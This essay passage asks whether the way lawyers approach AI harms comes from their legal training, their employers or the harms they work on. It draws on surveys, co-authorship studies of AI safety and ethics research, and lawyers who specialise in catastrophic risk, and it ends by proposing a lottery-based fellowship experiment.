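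According to Harris, who summarised the academics' survey, 56% of respondents thought the law could help with long-term risks from AI, compared with 84% for climate change. More than two-thirds thought people living in the next 100 years had some legal basis to sue in at least some cases, and over half thought the same about people living later. Harris notes, however, that courts have never let future generations sue.

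The similar answers from experts and the public are weak evidence against a large effect of legal training. Respondents could say that future people deserve more protection without having to choose between a safety test and an appeals procedure, or to give up anything that benefits people living now. The academics still wanted to protect people living now more than future generations. The sample was also unusual, because it came from leading universities in English-speaking, common-law systems and 80.4% of the respondents were at least somewhat liberal.

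The researchers may also have hoped for this result. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) list their affiliation with LawAI, which works on the kind of risk that the surveys suggest lawyers should take seriously. One commenter on the Verfassungsblog article was unconvinced and called law a fundamentally retrospective discipline.

### Employers and the harms people work on

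People may adopt the views that suit their employer or funder, or reason in whatever way fits the harm they study, rather than follow their training. If employers matter most, we would expect a lawyer who moves from a civil-rights group to a frontier AI company to change her mind about the same case. If the harm matters most, she would ask for an appeal in the home-care case and for testing in the dangerous-model case, whoever pays her.

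The large studies of AI research provide some evidence on both explanations, but less than their headline figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, none of them law conferences, and used keywords and a language model to select those on safety or ethics. They concluded that social and institutional barriers keep the two fields apart more than intellectual ones do, and pointed to separate conferences, departments and sources of funding. That fits the employer explanation, but they measured who writes papers with whom and did not record what the researchers had studied or who paid them.

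The study found a real but moderate separation between safety and ethics researchers. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random. More than half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

The most connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was 86.4% with random labels, so nearly all of this dependence on a few people comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

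Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide better evidence that the harm matters. In the papers they reviewed, AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worked on unreliable benchmarks, undocumented training data, attempts to get past a model's safeguards and the lack of international coordination. They often wanted the same thing for different purposes. For example, ethics researchers wanted AI systems to give explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted explanations to help prevent the failure. Computer scientists write much of the work in both fields, so legal training is unlikely to be the main cause of this difference.

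Employers could still be part of the cause. The ethics papers came from two conferences, but nearly four-fifths of the safety papers came from a search of selected organisations and individual researchers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Any difference between the two sets of papers may therefore partly reflect differences between universities and AI laboratories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of the most hostile disputes, but they did not study either.

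Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields has become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This could mean that safety researchers took up new problems as AI systems came into wider use. It could also mean, as they acknowledge, that researchers in both fields now use the same AI writing tools.

People also choose which harms to work on. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists thought extinction far more likely than the skilled forecasters did. The specialists may have learned something that the forecasters had not, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried.

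### Lawyers who work on catastrophic risk

Lawyers who specialise in catastrophic risk are a useful test of how far legal training determines a person's outlook, because they have the same training as civil-rights lawyers but work on the same subject as safety researchers. If training fully determined their outlook, they would still start with the injured person and ask who is accountable to that person.

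In a podcast interview with Hear This Idea (2021), Winter said that researchers in this field should choose questions by priority and use law to try to solve the biggest problems in the world, not just the biggest problems within law. In a paper for LawAI, Phillips-Robins defended acting on uncertain probabilities, and Weil, a law professor, calculated damages from the expected loss in a catastrophe. These lawyers' aims are much closer to those of safety researchers than to those of the lawyers who represented Michigan's benefit claimants.

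Legal scholars' training is easier to see in the tools they choose. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) describes future generations as a new "holder of legal interest" in the world's constitutions. About a third of the constitutions now in force mention them. A safety researcher worried about future generations would probably ask first whether these clauses had made any disaster less likely. There is little sign so far that they have, since Harris reports that even strong protections of this kind go unenforced.

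The pattern suggests that the harm largely determines a lawyer's goal, while legal training influences how the lawyer pursues it. But for LawAI's staff, the effects of the employer and the harm are hard to tell apart because both favor the same goal. Public Citizen's example helps a little to separate them, because this consumer-rights group took up catastrophic AI risk without changing its general purpose. Its goal in the November 2026 case was prevention, but it still used a lawsuit.

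These lawyers all chose to work on the subject, and some probably cared about catastrophes before they studied law. An organisation offering fellowships in this field could find out more at little cost. If it had 200 equally qualified applicants for 100 places, it could choose the fellows by lottery and ask all 200 applicants about the home-care claim and the dangerous model a year later. The two groups would have the same legal training and, on average, the same earlier views, so any clear difference in their answers would come from the fellows' work.
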